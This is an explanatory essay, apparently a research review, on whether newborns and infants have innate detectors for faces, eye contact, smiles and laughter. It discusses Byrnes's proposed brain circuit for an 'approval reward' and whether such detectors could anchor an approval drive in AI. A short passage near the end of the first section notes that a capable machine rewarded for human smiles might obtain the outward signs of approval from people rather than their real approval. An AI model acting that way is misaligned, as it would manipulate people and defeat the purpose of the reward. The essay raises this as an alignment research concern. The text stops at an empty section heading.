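# Faces, gaze, smiles and laughter as innate signs of approval, and whether they could anchor an artificial approval drive

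## What it takes to detect approval

Infants look at faces and turn toward voices from the first days of life, and within a few months they smile at a person who meets their eyes. Many psychologists explain the earliest of these responses by innate detectors, which are brain circuits that pick out a simple pattern of sight or sound before the infant could have learned it. If some of these detectors respond to signs of other people's pleasure, they could help explain why people care so much about approval. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls an innate reward of this kind "approval reward", and it might be possible to build something similar into a machine.

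An infant sets one block on top of another and looks up, and the mother meets the infant's eyes and smiles. An adult in the room sees at once that she approves of the tower. To reach the same result, the infant's brain has to detect that someone is there, that she is attending to the infant, that she is pleased, and that she is pleased with the infant or with what the infant just did. Approval requires all four, since a mother can smile at a phone call with her infant in full view.

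Each step has a candidate cue, a pattern of sight or sound that a simple detector can pick out.

| What the infant has to detect | Cue that might serve | How the cue can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there | A face or a voice (a presence cue) | A photograph, a radio |
| She is attending to me | Eye contact (a direction cue) | Her eyes rest on the infant while her mind is elsewhere |
| She is pleased | A smile, laughter, a warm tone (a valence cue) | A smile out of politeness |
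| She is pleased with me or with what I did | Contingency: the smile comes after the act and stays away without it | Something else amuses her at the same moment |

Contingency means that one person's behaviour depends, moment by moment, on what another person has just done. In *Recognizing Communicative Intentions in Infancy*, the developmental psychologist Gergely Csibra (2010) illustrates how contingency can be evidence of another person with the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement who hears tapping in the wall. The tapping could be mice, so the prisoner knocks. If the tapping stops during the knocking and then starts again, and the same thing happens on a second and third try, somebody is probably on the other side.

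The prisoner still has no idea whether the neighbour is friendly. Csibra similarly argues that an infant can register being addressed before working out anything about the message. He treats eye contact, contingent responses and "motherese", the slow, high-pitched speech that adults use with babies, as signals that a message is meant for the infant. These signals don't show approval, because a scolding mother also looks at her child and responds to what the child did. The fourth step therefore seems to have no cue of its own. The infant has to combine a valence cue with contingency, probably over many repetitions, because one smile after one block could be a coincidence.

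Stipek, Recchia and McClintic (1992), in *Self-Evaluation in Young Children*, compared how often children aged one to three looked at an experimenter after producing an outcome themselves and after the experimenter had produced the same outcome. They needed this comparison because a baby may look up after any interesting event. Only children older than 21 months looked up more when the outcome was their own. On their account, younger children enjoy making things happen but don't anticipate how anyone will react.

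In *On being the object of attention*, the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy (2003) describes a related behaviour at a much younger age. Between seven and ten months, infants repeat acts that have won them laughter or praise, and look to people's faces as they do it. Both findings can be right, because the two-year-old who looks up from a finished tower is looking for a reaction that hasn't come yet, while a nine-month-old who claps again after a laugh is repeating an act that has already got one. Any learner that found laughter rewarding would repeat the act, whatever it understood.

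### Reward and the grounding problem

"Rewarding" has a technical sense here, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with trial and error. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual set-up. At each time step a component called the critic scores the current situation with a number, the reward signal. The learner adjusts its behaviour so as to maximise the total it expects to receive in future, often with later signals counting for less:

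$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r$ is the reward signal at each step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight the further they are in the future.

Barto stresses that an animal's critic is part of its nervous system. The mother's smile is a reward only in the everyday sense. The reward signal is whatever the infant's brain produces on detecting the smile, and if it produces nothing, the smile can't reinforce anything. Barto also separates primary rewards, such as food, from secondary reinforcers, which become reinforcing through repeated pairing with something already rewarding.

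Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function (the rule that turns situations into numbers) as given. Evolution has to supply this function for an animal, whereas an engineer writes it for a machine. It is fairly easy to see how evolution does this for sugar. Receptors on the tongue respond to the molecule, and nerves carry the result to circuits whose layout the genes can specify. Approval is harder to explain, because no receptor responds to a mother's good opinion of a tower her child has built.

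The grounding problem arises if an infant acquires all of its concepts by learning. A pattern of activity in its brain will come to stand for "Mother likes what I made", but that pattern doesn't exist at conception, and which neurons take part will depend on the child's history. So the genes cannot wire a reward to it. Learning cannot make the connection by itself either, because it needs some signal to mark when approval really occurred.

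Genes can specify a crude detector. Csibra describes its innate triggers as two darker blobs on the upper part of an object, high and slow speech, and responses whose timing depends at least loosely on the infant's own behaviour. Such a detector will fire at the wrong things, but if it fires at a real mother often enough, whatever else the infant perceives at those moments can take on the same significance. Csibra thinks infants learn their own names this way. Parents tend to say the name in motherese while making eye contact and playing responsively. Infants recognise it at around four and a half months, when they are unlikely to understand that it refers to them, and by about six months they turn their heads when they hear it.

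An anchor is a built-in detector whose output keeps a learned sense of approval tied to something outside the learner. Without one, a learner could come to treat almost anything as approval, and nothing would correct it.

The grounding problem is less serious if some concepts are innate, as some philosophers believe. In *Innateness in Mind* (2026), Peter Carruthers argues that infants have an innate system for understanding minds, with built-in concepts that may include seeing, intending, thinking and telling. If he is right, genes could connect a reward to such concepts. But his tentative list does not include being pleased with someone, so detecting approval would still require either another innate concept or some learning.

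### What "innate" does and does not mean

Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". Others doubt that the word is worth keeping. Carruthers reports Paul Griffiths's argument that it conflates three ideas: that a trait develops reliably in many environments, that every member of the species has it, and that natural selection designed it. Real traits often have only one or two of these properties, and people who call a trait innate then infer one property from another. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined many definitions to see whether the everyday notion matches anything coherent in science. Carruthers replies that disputes about the mind were always about what people learn and how, and he treats Griffiths's three properties, along with early appearance, only as evidence that a trait is unlearned.

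For cues like faces and smiles, a slightly narrower definition is easier to test. A response is innate if it develops without experience of the cue itself. A chick that responds to faces without having seen one meets this definition, even if it needed light and food to develop normally.

Innate responses can change. Carruthers notes that bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, yet people come to enjoy them. An innate response also need not be present at birth, since some traits, such as puberty, develop later without being learned. And a response that is present at birth may have been learned before birth. Csibra discusses two-day-old infants, who prefer motherese to ordinary adult speech when a stranger is speaking. Newborns with deaf parents show the same preference, though their parents could hardly have taught it to them. When the infant's own mother speaks, the preference reverses. Csibra's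 explanation is that the infant has spent months in the womb hearing her talk to other adults. If he is right, two-day-olds already have both an unlearned preference and a learned one, which is a good reason to be careful about inferring that a response is innate because newborns show it.

There is also a serious case that approval becomes rewarding entirely through learning. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* describes how this could happen. A caregiver's moods coincide with things that already matter to the infant. A contented parent brings food, warmth and touch, and an angry one brings loud, unpleasant noise. Through general-purpose learning, the child picks up the correlation and comes to value the parent's good mood for its own sake. In Barto's terms, approval starts out as a secondary reinforcer.

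The paper presents this account as a possibility and reports no experiment that would rule out an innate contribution. Even so, the account means that showing one-year-olds love praise won't distinguish the two views, because a year of meals and cuddles would produce the same result. Useful evidence has to come from infants too young to have learned the pairing, or from animals and people who missed the relevant experience.

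### How early is "before theory of mind"?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to other people. A child who has it could work out by reasoning that someone approves, without a special detector, so the cues are most interesting in infants who don't have it yet.

The usual test is the false-belief task. A child hears a story in which Sally puts her ball in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. Younger children tend to name the place where the ball really is. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) describe the standard view that children master the task at around four and that this marks the arrival of a full theory of mind. However, children who have begun to pass the false-belief task start failing the easier control version, in which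 the character's belief is true. One explanation is that four-year-olds rely on a shortcut about who has seen what, which would mean that they only come to understand belief later. Another is that they do understand belief but the control question confuses them.

Other researchers think that four is much too late. Carruthers points to dozens of experiments in which children between six months and three years seemed to track false beliefs through where they looked or whom they helped, and he thinks the underlying system matures within the first few months of life. On his account, younger children fail the spoken test partly because they have to suppress the obvious answer. They may also misunderstand the question, because in everyday speech "I think he's in the kitchen" is mostly a remark about where he is.

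The infant results have replicated poorly. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) reviews many failures to repeat a well-known finding with two-year-olds, which relied on whether children look in advance to where a mistaken person will go. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, then ran a large test across many laboratories with an easier distinction, between a person who knows something and a person who doesn't. The 703 adults looked in different places in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Carruthers already regards this kind of looking measure as unreliable, so the failure weakens his position less than it might seem to. Even where infants do succeed, a simpler rule may explain it, such as that people go to where they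 last saw something, which *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) lists among the rival explanations.

A child may not need to understand false beliefs to detect approval. To see that a mother likes the tower, the child needs some grasp of her attitude, but doesn't need to understand that she might be mistaken. According to *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech* (2024), children typically understand by about age two that two people can want different things, but pass false-belief tests only at about five, a year later than most estimates. The children in the experiments by Stipek and colleagues also began to look up after their own achievements at roughly two. This may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the idea that detecting approval requires only the earlier ability.

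For approval, "before theory of mind" most plausibly means before about age two. Anyone who shares Carruthers's view will accept only evidence from the first weeks or months of life.

### Attending, being rewarded and reading

Claims about infants and social cues often don't distinguish between attending to a cue, finding it rewarding, and reading it as approval.

Attention is the easiest response to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of approval. Csibra points out that an animal for which a direct stare means an attack would also benefit from noticing staring eyes quickly. Looking longer at a face therefore doesn't prove that the viewer likes it.

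He thinks that human infants do enjoy eye contact, and the evidence is reasonably good. Infants of three to six months smile less at a person who has broken eye contact, even if she keeps responding to them. At five months, they smile less when an adult's eyes shift by only five degrees, toward one of the infant's ears. But smiling doesn't quite measure reward in Barto's sense. For that, an experimenter would have to show that infants do something more often *because* eye contact follows it.

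Reading approval from these signs is harder still. Beier and Spelke (2012), in *Infants' developing understanding of social gaze*, review many of the same responses to eye contact and conclude that it remains unclear how infants understand gaze. Caution is needed because infants can show pleasure when no one is there to approve of them. In an example Csibra gives, two-month-olds who learned that kicking a leg would move a mobile began to smile and coo at it. They enjoyed the contingency between their kicks and the mobile's movement.

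Reddy credits infants with more awareness. She argues that by two to four months they feel other people's attention as directed at them, before they can form any concept of attention. She considers the objection that this early behaviour is hard-wired and only looks like emotion, perhaps because it gets adults to provide care. She replies that the responses vary too much for that, since the same infant may meet a gaze with delight, distress, indifference, or a coy smile and a turn of the head. This variation is evidence against a single fixed reflex, but weaker evidence against several simple detectors whose effects depend on whether the infant is tired or hungry. Even if Reddy is right, awareness of attention takes the infant only to the second of the four steps. A convincing test of whether infants read approval would have to show that they respond differently to a smile at their own act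 than to an equally warm smile at something else.

An infant might not need to recognize approval for an approval drive to start developing. If a smile that follows an act is rewarding in itself, the infant will seek out such smiles, and the concept of approval can form later around experiences the infant already values. So it is an open question whether people have innate detectors of approval, or have innate detectors only for some of the steps in recognizing it and learn the rest.

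Even if such detectors could be built into a machine, they might not keep it seeking people's real approval rather than just the outward signs. Infants grow up among people who mostly smile because they are pleased, and an infant has few ways of getting a smile out of someone who isn't. A capable machine might have many, which is the main worry about proposals to reward AI for human smiles.

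## A proposed brain circuit that turns innate detectors into a drive for approval

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, turned the grounding problem into a general argument about what genes can do. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to value trees, and the AI will learn a good concept of a tree during training. The engineer could write a program that finds this concept inside the network and counts the trees the AI believes exist, but would have to write it before training, when nobody knows which parts of the network will represent trees. The same difficulty applies to genes, so Turner infers that no inherited circuit can fire when, and only when, a person thinks about death, family, or somebody of higher status. But genes can attach a reaction to raw sensory input, because the nerve fibres from the eye end in predictable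 places, so Turner has no objection to an innate detector for cute faces.

Turner argues that genes could not rely on learned concepts settling in roughly the same place in every brain, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept "person" would miss it in them, yet they still care about other people. He first put the chance that genes reach such concepts by some trick at under 4 percent, then changed it to 8 and then 3 percent within the year. Although the title of his argument suggests more certainty, he raised the estimate to 30 percent in October 2024 after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen region.

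Several commenters on the essay thought that evolution had solved the problem. One proposed "proxy matching", in which a crude inherited detector trains a better, learned one. A newly hatched chick has a detector for large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents. During a short critical period the chick learns what that particular thing looks like, and afterwards it follows only that. Turner replied that imprinting depends on things the chick can see, so the genes never had to specify an abstract concept. He couldn't think of a crude detector that would reliably detect "this person is cheating me". Approval seems to be abstract in the way cheating is, and Byrnes's model is an attempt to build a drive for it from detectors about as crude as the chick's.

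### Detectors and predictors

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and in this account it starts out knowing nothing. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits. Rewards come from the Steering Subsystem, which does simple calculations on sensory data and has no access to what the cortex's concepts mean. Its spider detector, for instance, will fire at a harmless centipede and miss an oddly shaped venomous spider that sits still.

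Byrnes thinks that nearly all animals also have innate detectors for members of their own species, since they mate with, fight, feed and huddle against each other in ways they don't have to learn. In humans these would respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. He places the visual detectors in or near the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs the eyes, and recordings from there are one way to check this. All the detectors switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem. In 2024 Byrnes called this signal the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He renamed it the "social attention reflex" in April 2026, a month before the revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), came out. The new name suggests a fast, involuntary response, like a startle.

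Byrnes's proposal uses short-term predictors to explain why people also react to others who aren't in the room. Each predictor takes in activity from the cortex and learns to predict an innate signal. It compares its output with the actual signal and uses the error to adjust its connections. Its output can also set off the innate reaction by itself, which is why someone can get nervous when told there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the flag.

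A simple learning rule shows how a new sign acquires this power:

$$w \leftarrow w + a(r - w)$$

Here $w$ is how strongly the sign, such as footsteps in the hall, activates the flag. The detector's output $r$ is 1 if a person then comes into view and 0 if nobody does, and $a$ is the learning rate. With $w$ starting at 0 and $a = 0.1$, the first pairing brings $w$ to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After $n$ pairings $w = 1 - 0.9^n$, which is about 0.65 after ten. If the footsteps then come ten times and nobody appears, $w$ loses a tenth of its value each time and drops to about 0.23. If a person follows the footsteps half the time, $w$ eventually hovers around 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and not Byrnes's, and a real predictor would have many inputs at once. But the example shows how a crude detector can anchor a learned sign, which keeps its strength only as long as the detector keeps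 firing along with it.

A reader objected that this kind of learning would be far too indiscriminate, because nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes after a spider lands on one in a dark basement. Byrnes thinks a little fear does attach to the bike, the basement and the lighting, but too little to notice, and that later encounters with spider-free bikes erase it. He would expect a noticeable effect if spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places. The rule above gives a similar result, with $w$ at 0.1 after one spider and about 0.41 after five.

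However, a predictor that can trigger the reaction can also confirm its own predictions. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes sketches how a small child might get over a fear of strangers. An innate detector registers an unfamiliar adult, the child gets scared, and a predictor learns to expect fear around this person. Then the stranger stays and plays for a while, and nothing bad happens. Other innate circuits switch the fear off, and the predictor learns that this adult is safe. If the Steering Subsystem always followed the prediction, the child would stay scared. Such an anchor therefore works only if innate circuits sometimes override the learned signal.

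### Reading another person's feelings

The flag indicates that somebody is there. A drive toward approval also requires the Steering Subsystem to register how that person feels, and the model has no innate detector for this. In Byrnes's model, that information comes from the observer's experience of their own feelings.

In Byrnes's proposal, the cortex first learns a concept of pleasure, along with many other concepts, from interoception, the sense of the state of one's own body. A short-term predictor then learns which pattern in the cortex occurs with the actual pleasure signal in the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares this predictor to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something. Separately, the cortex learns that pleasure tends to occur with smiling.

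Now a woman called Zoe walks in and smiles. The flag comes on and, for a fraction of a second, shifts the observer's attention from their own body to Zoe. During that moment the concept of pleasure no longer has to match what the observer feels, so Zoe's smile can activate it. The predictor responds to the concept as usual by sending a pleasure signal down to the Steering Subsystem. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as Zoe's pleasure, not the observer's. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", though he adds that even "simulation" may be too grand a word for a learned association between Zoe and a feeling.

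The predictor must not learn while this is happening. Suppose the observer is tired and hungry when Zoe smiles. The concept of pleasure is active but the observer's own pleasure signal is absent, so $r = 0$, and the rule above would weaken the link by a tenth. Repeated meetings with cheerful people would make the link fade away. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem prevents this by setting the learning rate $a$ to zero unless the observer is attending to their own feelings. The predictor learns only from the observer's own pleasure, and the circuit then applies what it has learned to other people.

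A brain can have several predictors for the same signal. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, a predictor that works from sight learns to associate her with stress and raises the observer's heart rate as she approaches. Another predictor, which works from the concept of stress, responds when Zoe herself seems stressed. This method works only for feelings. Knowing that Zoe is looking at a saxophone can't directly trigger a social instinct, because no innate circuit responds to saxophones.

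The link from smiles to pleasure matters most for approval, and Byrnes says little about how people acquire it. He suggests that they notice themselves smiling when they are pleased, or pick up the regularity in some other way. But infants can't see their own faces, so they would need some way to match the smile they feel to the smile they see. They might learn this from a parent who imitates their expressions, or from good moments when both of them smile. If they learn mainly from shared good moments, the model comes close to the account in which infants learn to value a parent's good mood because it coincides with food and warmth. The two would still differ, because in Byrnes's model the infant has to learn only to *recognise* the other person's pleasure, and the circuit that makes it rewarding is innate.

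### From sympathy to approval

Two further quantities decide what the observer's brain does with Zoe's pleasure. One is a signal for whether she is a friend or an enemy, and the other is how much arousal she provokes, meaning a brief jump in alertness. Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a formula captures most of it:

$$R = g \cdot f \cdot s \cdot p$$

The reward is $R$. The gate $g$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 when it is off, and $p$ is positive if Zoe seems pleased and negative if she seems displeased. $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $s$ is the size of the arousal. So a friend's pleasure and an enemy's misery are rewarding, while an enemy's pleasure is unpleasant, which is why Byrnes calls it the "compassion / spite circuit". He doesn't think arousal is purely a multiplier, since enough of it can be unpleasant in itself.

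Byrnes leaves open how the brain sets $f$, but suggests that $f$ drifts toward "friend" for people who are around when good things happen, such as someone who brings food. Arousal depends on how much seems to be at stake. A neighbour and a boss may both be friends, but the boss's mood matters more. Byrnes used to think that people want approval mainly from those they admire, but now thinks they want it from those with whom the stakes feel high. For example, he says his nine-year-old craves his parents' admiration but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

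The formula rewards Zoe's pleasure, whatever the cause, but a drive for approval needs her to be pleased with the observer. Byrnes argues that no further ingredient is necessary because of when the circuit fires.

He thinks the brainstem has a detector for eye contact. Most other signs of a person, such as a voice through a wall or a familiar walk seen from behind, can reach an observer whether or not that person is aware of them. But when Zoe makes eye contact, she is almost certainly thinking about the observer just as the observer's circuit is responding to her feelings. If she is pleased then, she is probably pleased with the observer, or at least to see them. A learner that gets much of its social reward at such moments will come to want Zoe to be pleased *with it*, not just to be happy.

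The same reasoning applies to someone who turns to face the observer, even in sunglasses, and to someone who walks up and says "hey". Byrnes expects detectors for being the target of attention to be very old, since a mouse needs to notice when a fox turns toward it. One reader asked how a brainstem that doesn't understand words could register that Zoe's "hey" is an attempt to get the observer's attention. Byrnes answered that it doesn't have to, because people's brains respond to loud, high-pitched or nearby sounds and to waving hands, and Zoe has learned from experience what makes people turn round. A person's own name works because a predictor has learned to trigger the same response to it.

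The model uses timing in place of contingency. Timing is less reliable, because the circuit also delivers its reward when someone looks straight at an infant while smiling about something else. Byrnes's argument only requires that such cases be fairly rare, so that over thousands of encounters "pleased with me" predicts the reward better than "pleased" does. This seems plausible for an infant whose parents play with it for much of the day, but Byrnes gives no measurements of how often people who make eye contact are thinking about the person they are looking at.

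The argument also implies that people can differ in how much they want approval relative to how much they care about others' happiness. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a stranger at the edge of vision would get most of the reward while being the object of attention, and so would want approval relatively strongly. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern. They respond readily to people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, so they might care about others' feelings about as much as anyone while having a weaker drive to be liked. He also guesses, without having checked, that thrill-seekers lean toward wanting status.

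In November 2025 Byrnes, in *Social drives 1*, sorted the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

"Approval reward" therefore refers to the circuit firing in certain situations, not to a separate part of the brain. Byrnes attributes a lot of behaviour to it, including seeking credit, avoiding blame and following the norms of people one admires.

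Byrnes uses the predictors to explain why much of this behaviour happens when nobody is watching. An inherited circuit can detect a spider in view but not one that a person believes is nearby. If only visible spiders were unpleasant, people would learn to shut their eyes when they saw one. He proposes that predictors also feed into the reward circuit, so the unseen spider stays unpleasant. Approval works the same way, so someone who realises an hour late that a remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment. Byrnes thinks that people also get a faint version of this reward by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this is part of pride. The drive is far more useful when the reward doesn't depend on a face being present. However, this also creates more opportunities for the reward not to match what other people really feel.

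### Are smiles themselves innate signs of approval?

In Byrnes's model, the cues for presence and direction are innate, but people mostly learn to read pleasure. A stronger view is that a smile or a laugh is itself an innate sign of pleasure. The commenter who proposed proxy matching to Turner held a version of this view, in which old brain circuits display a person's emotions through facial expression, tone of voice, pupil size and blinking, and matching circuits in other people detect the display. Those detectors then train the cortex's concept of what others feel.

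When a reader suggested a similar idea, Byrnes replied that it was probably wrong, or at least not the main explanation. His first reason was that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against the *sight* of a smile being necessary, but blind people can still hear laughter and warm voices, so it doesn't rule out innate valence cues in sound. His second reason was about microexpressions, facial expressions too brief for most people to notice. Innate triggers such as spiders and sudden noises are very noticeable, so Byrnes doubts that microexpressions could have triggered innate reactions many times a day for years without anyone becoming aware of them. This objection doesn't apply to ordinary smiles and laughter, which everybody notices.

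Byrnes does think that people *produce* some expressions innately, including laughter and the Duchenne smile, which also tightens the muscles around the eyes. But people could recognise an innate smile without an innate smile detector, just as they can recognise a limp without a special circuit for limps. He also allows that rats might make a particular squeak when happy, and that other rats might find the squeak rewarding without learning. If rats can have an innate cue of pleasure, there is no obvious reason in principle why humans couldn't.

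The two views lead to different expectations about the evidence.

| Evidence | If only presence and direction cues are innate | If smiles and laughter are innate signs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns and young infants | They favour faces and direct gaze, and respond to happy expressions only after experience with them | They respond to smiles, laughter or warm voices without that experience, at birth or once the response matures |
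| Animals reared without faces | They recognise a face on first sight but have to learn what expressions mean | They react appropriately to a friendly or threatening expression on first sight |
| People born blind | They want approval as much as anyone, because voices and touch also activate the flag | Their wish for approval is weaker or develops later, unless laughter and tone of voice are enough |
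| Smiles as rewards | A smile gains its power gradually, and loses it if smiles keep preceding something bad | A smile reinforces behaviour from the start, and some of its power survives bad experiences |
| Brain recordings | Fast responses below the cortex pick out faces and gaze | Some of those fast responses also separate happy from angry expressions |

A result in the right-hand column would be compatible with the rest of Byrnes's circuit. An innate response to laughter could be a useful extra input, because it would give the infant an early and independent way to check whether someone is pleased. Such cues would also make it easier to anchor an approval drive in a machine built on the model, since its designers wouldn't have to rely on the machine learning what pleasure is from humanlike feelings of its own.

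### How firm the model is

Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his argument proceeds. He considers the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning rates and about the read-out of other people's feelings. The compassion / spite circuit, and the explanation of approval that depends on it, are much more speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has identified the neurons for the flag or for the friend-or-enemy signal, and his suggested locations are guesses.

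Even the rock-solid part is controversial. Anyone who agrees with Carruthers that infants have innate concepts of mental states will reject the claim that the cortex learns everything from scratch, and with it much of the need for such a roundabout mechanism. It is also unclear how much genes could specify. *The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's argument on the basis of behaviour genetics. A commenter on it estimates that describing the inherited reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. A few detectors for smiles and laughter would fit easily into thousands of lines.

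In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives reasons for thinking the drive is innate, but they are suggestive at most. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could help him more. The drive also varies a lot between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. But people could also learn the drive in infancy, keep it after the original rewards stop, and extend it to film stars. Byrnes also argues by elimination, since he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, but he hasn't ruled out innate cues of pleasure as an alternative.

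Readers have questioned whether the learned parts of Byrnes's circuit would stay in place. One argued that the thought "she's happy" has too little in common with feeling happy for the read-out to work. If the two did overlap enough, the reader added, people could reward themselves by telling themselves that everyone around them was happy, so an innate link to facial cues would be safer. Byrnes compared happiness to juggling, since "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts that share a concept. He also said that people can't just decide to believe someone is happy when they can see that she isn't, although they do sometimes talk themselves into it. Part of his reasoning depends on details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss in public, so others can't assess that part.

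Another reader proposed a test. If contact with other people maintains our sense of what their feelings mean, then someone who saw no human face for months, even in pictures, should start to lose that sense and might come to resemble a psychopath. Byrnes declined to make this prediction. He argued that adults can still understand their memories from decades ago, so the relevant concepts must be fairly stable after early childhood, and any drift might take much longer than months. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test. In the learning rule, how fast an unsupported sign fades depends entirely on $a$, which Byrnes does not estimate.

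He proposes a direct experiment. Researchers would first have to find one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, then trace the groups of neurons it sends signals to. One of those groups should be the flag.

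## Experiments on what newborns and fetuses look at

Byrnes's proposed experiment would start from an innate face detector. The best-known evidence that people have one comes from *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (Goren, Sarty and Wu, 1975), which tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow either of two scrambled faces or a blank. According to *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991), the delivery staff and experimenters wore partial masks, so the babies had hardly seen a whole face before. Psychologists largely ignored the result for more than a decade, perhaps because it was hard to reconcile with studies in which one-month-olds showed no such preference.

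### The tracking experiment

In *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991), Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies at a mean age of 37 minutes. The experimenter laid each baby on its back in her lap, under a large protractor, with its head in line with the zero mark. She had three white, head-shaped cards, each about 17 by 19 centimetres. One showed the features of a face in black, another showed the same features jumbled, and the third was blank. She shuffled the cards and saw only their identical backs, so she didn't know which one she was holding up.

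She held a card about 20 centimetres from the baby's face until the baby looked at it, then moved it slowly along the protractor to one side, at about five degrees per second. If the baby's eyes or head turned more than 60 degrees, she went on to the other side. If the baby barely turned, she tried again, up to seven times. A card's score was the average of the baby's largest turns to the left and to the right, so the maximum was 90 degrees. Two observers who didn't know the purpose of the study read the angles off a video recording.

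On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the jumbled face for 40 and the blank card for 21. Having features made more than twice as much difference as having them in the right places. The gap between the face and the jumbled face is statistically reliable but small. Newborns can't follow a moving object smoothly. Their eyes jump to it each time it has moved about ten degrees to the side, so a gap of eight degrees amounts to less than one extra jump.

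The team then tested 41 newborns at another maternity hospital and added two simpler cards. One had three black squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and the other had the same squares upside down. The babies' eyes followed the drawn face farther than a scrambled face or the upside-down squares, though this time their head turns didn't differ. But the babies did not follow the upright squares reliably farther than the upside-down ones, which weakens the idea that three blobs in the right places are enough.

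Morton and Johnson think it unlikely that the babies learned about faces in their first hour, because a learned preference should grow with age. Among the 41 newborns, the preference was, if anything, slightly weaker in the older ones. In a later experiment with 20 babies on their second day, it was clearly weaker in the older ones.

### A preference that comes and goes

Maurer and Barrera (1981) found that one-month-olds looked equally long at normal and scrambled drawings of faces, while two-month-olds looked longer at the normal ones. They had reason to expect this, since one-month-olds rarely look inside a figure, even a face, and so may miss how the features are arranged. But together with the tracking results, it meant that babies prefer faces when they are nine minutes old, stop by one month and start again at two months. Neither gradual learning nor the steady growth of a single brain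 structure would produce that pattern.

Morton and Johnson suspected that the difference lay in the tests. In the usual test for older babies, the experimenter shows a single picture straight ahead and times how long the baby looks at it. When their team ran this test with four pictures, the 14 five-week-olds had no preference and the 15 ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, which was the usual result. The team then ran a test closer to tracking, in which the picture stayed still and the baby sat on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly rotated through 90 degrees, so the baby had to keep turning to keep the picture in view. In this test, 38 five-week-olds followed the face farther than the other pictures, and the ten-week-olds no longer showed a preference. The effect in the younger group came mainly from babies of 23 to 30 days, and even they did not favour the face over three plain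 squares.

If one test were just more sensitive than the other, it should have worked better at both ages. Morton and Johnson concluded that babies have two separate mechanisms. CONSPEC makes newborns turn toward anything laid out roughly like a face, even if they have never seen one. CONLERN learns what faces look like, and by about two months it controls how long a baby looks at them. In the second or third month, the maturing cortex also begins to suppress CONSPEC. Morton and Johnson place CONSPEC below the cortex, probably in pathways through the superior colliculus. Byrnes locates his face detector in or near the same structure.

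The theory adapts an explanation of imprinting in chicks, which one of Turner's commenters used as an example of proxy matching. Morton and Johnson considered several ways for CONSPEC to train CONLERN. CONSPEC might send a "learn now" signal whenever it finds a match, much as Byrnes's detectors train his short-term predictors. They preferred a simpler possibility, that the two have no direct connection inside the brain. CONSPEC would point the baby's eyes at faces, and CONLERN, which may be an ordinary learning system, would become good at recognizing them because it gets so much practice.

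The choice between these matters for anchoring because, in the simpler version, the innate detector decides what the baby learns about but never corrects what the baby has learned. If CONSPEC stops working at two months, it also can't keep supporting a learned sense of who is present, which in Byrnes's model needs a detector that keeps firing. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014) revised this part of the theory in *The two-process theory of face processing*. They now think the route below the cortex still helps adults notice faces, although most of the evidence comes from brain recordings, reaction times and adults with brain damage rather than from watching babies.

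### Faces or top-heavy patterns

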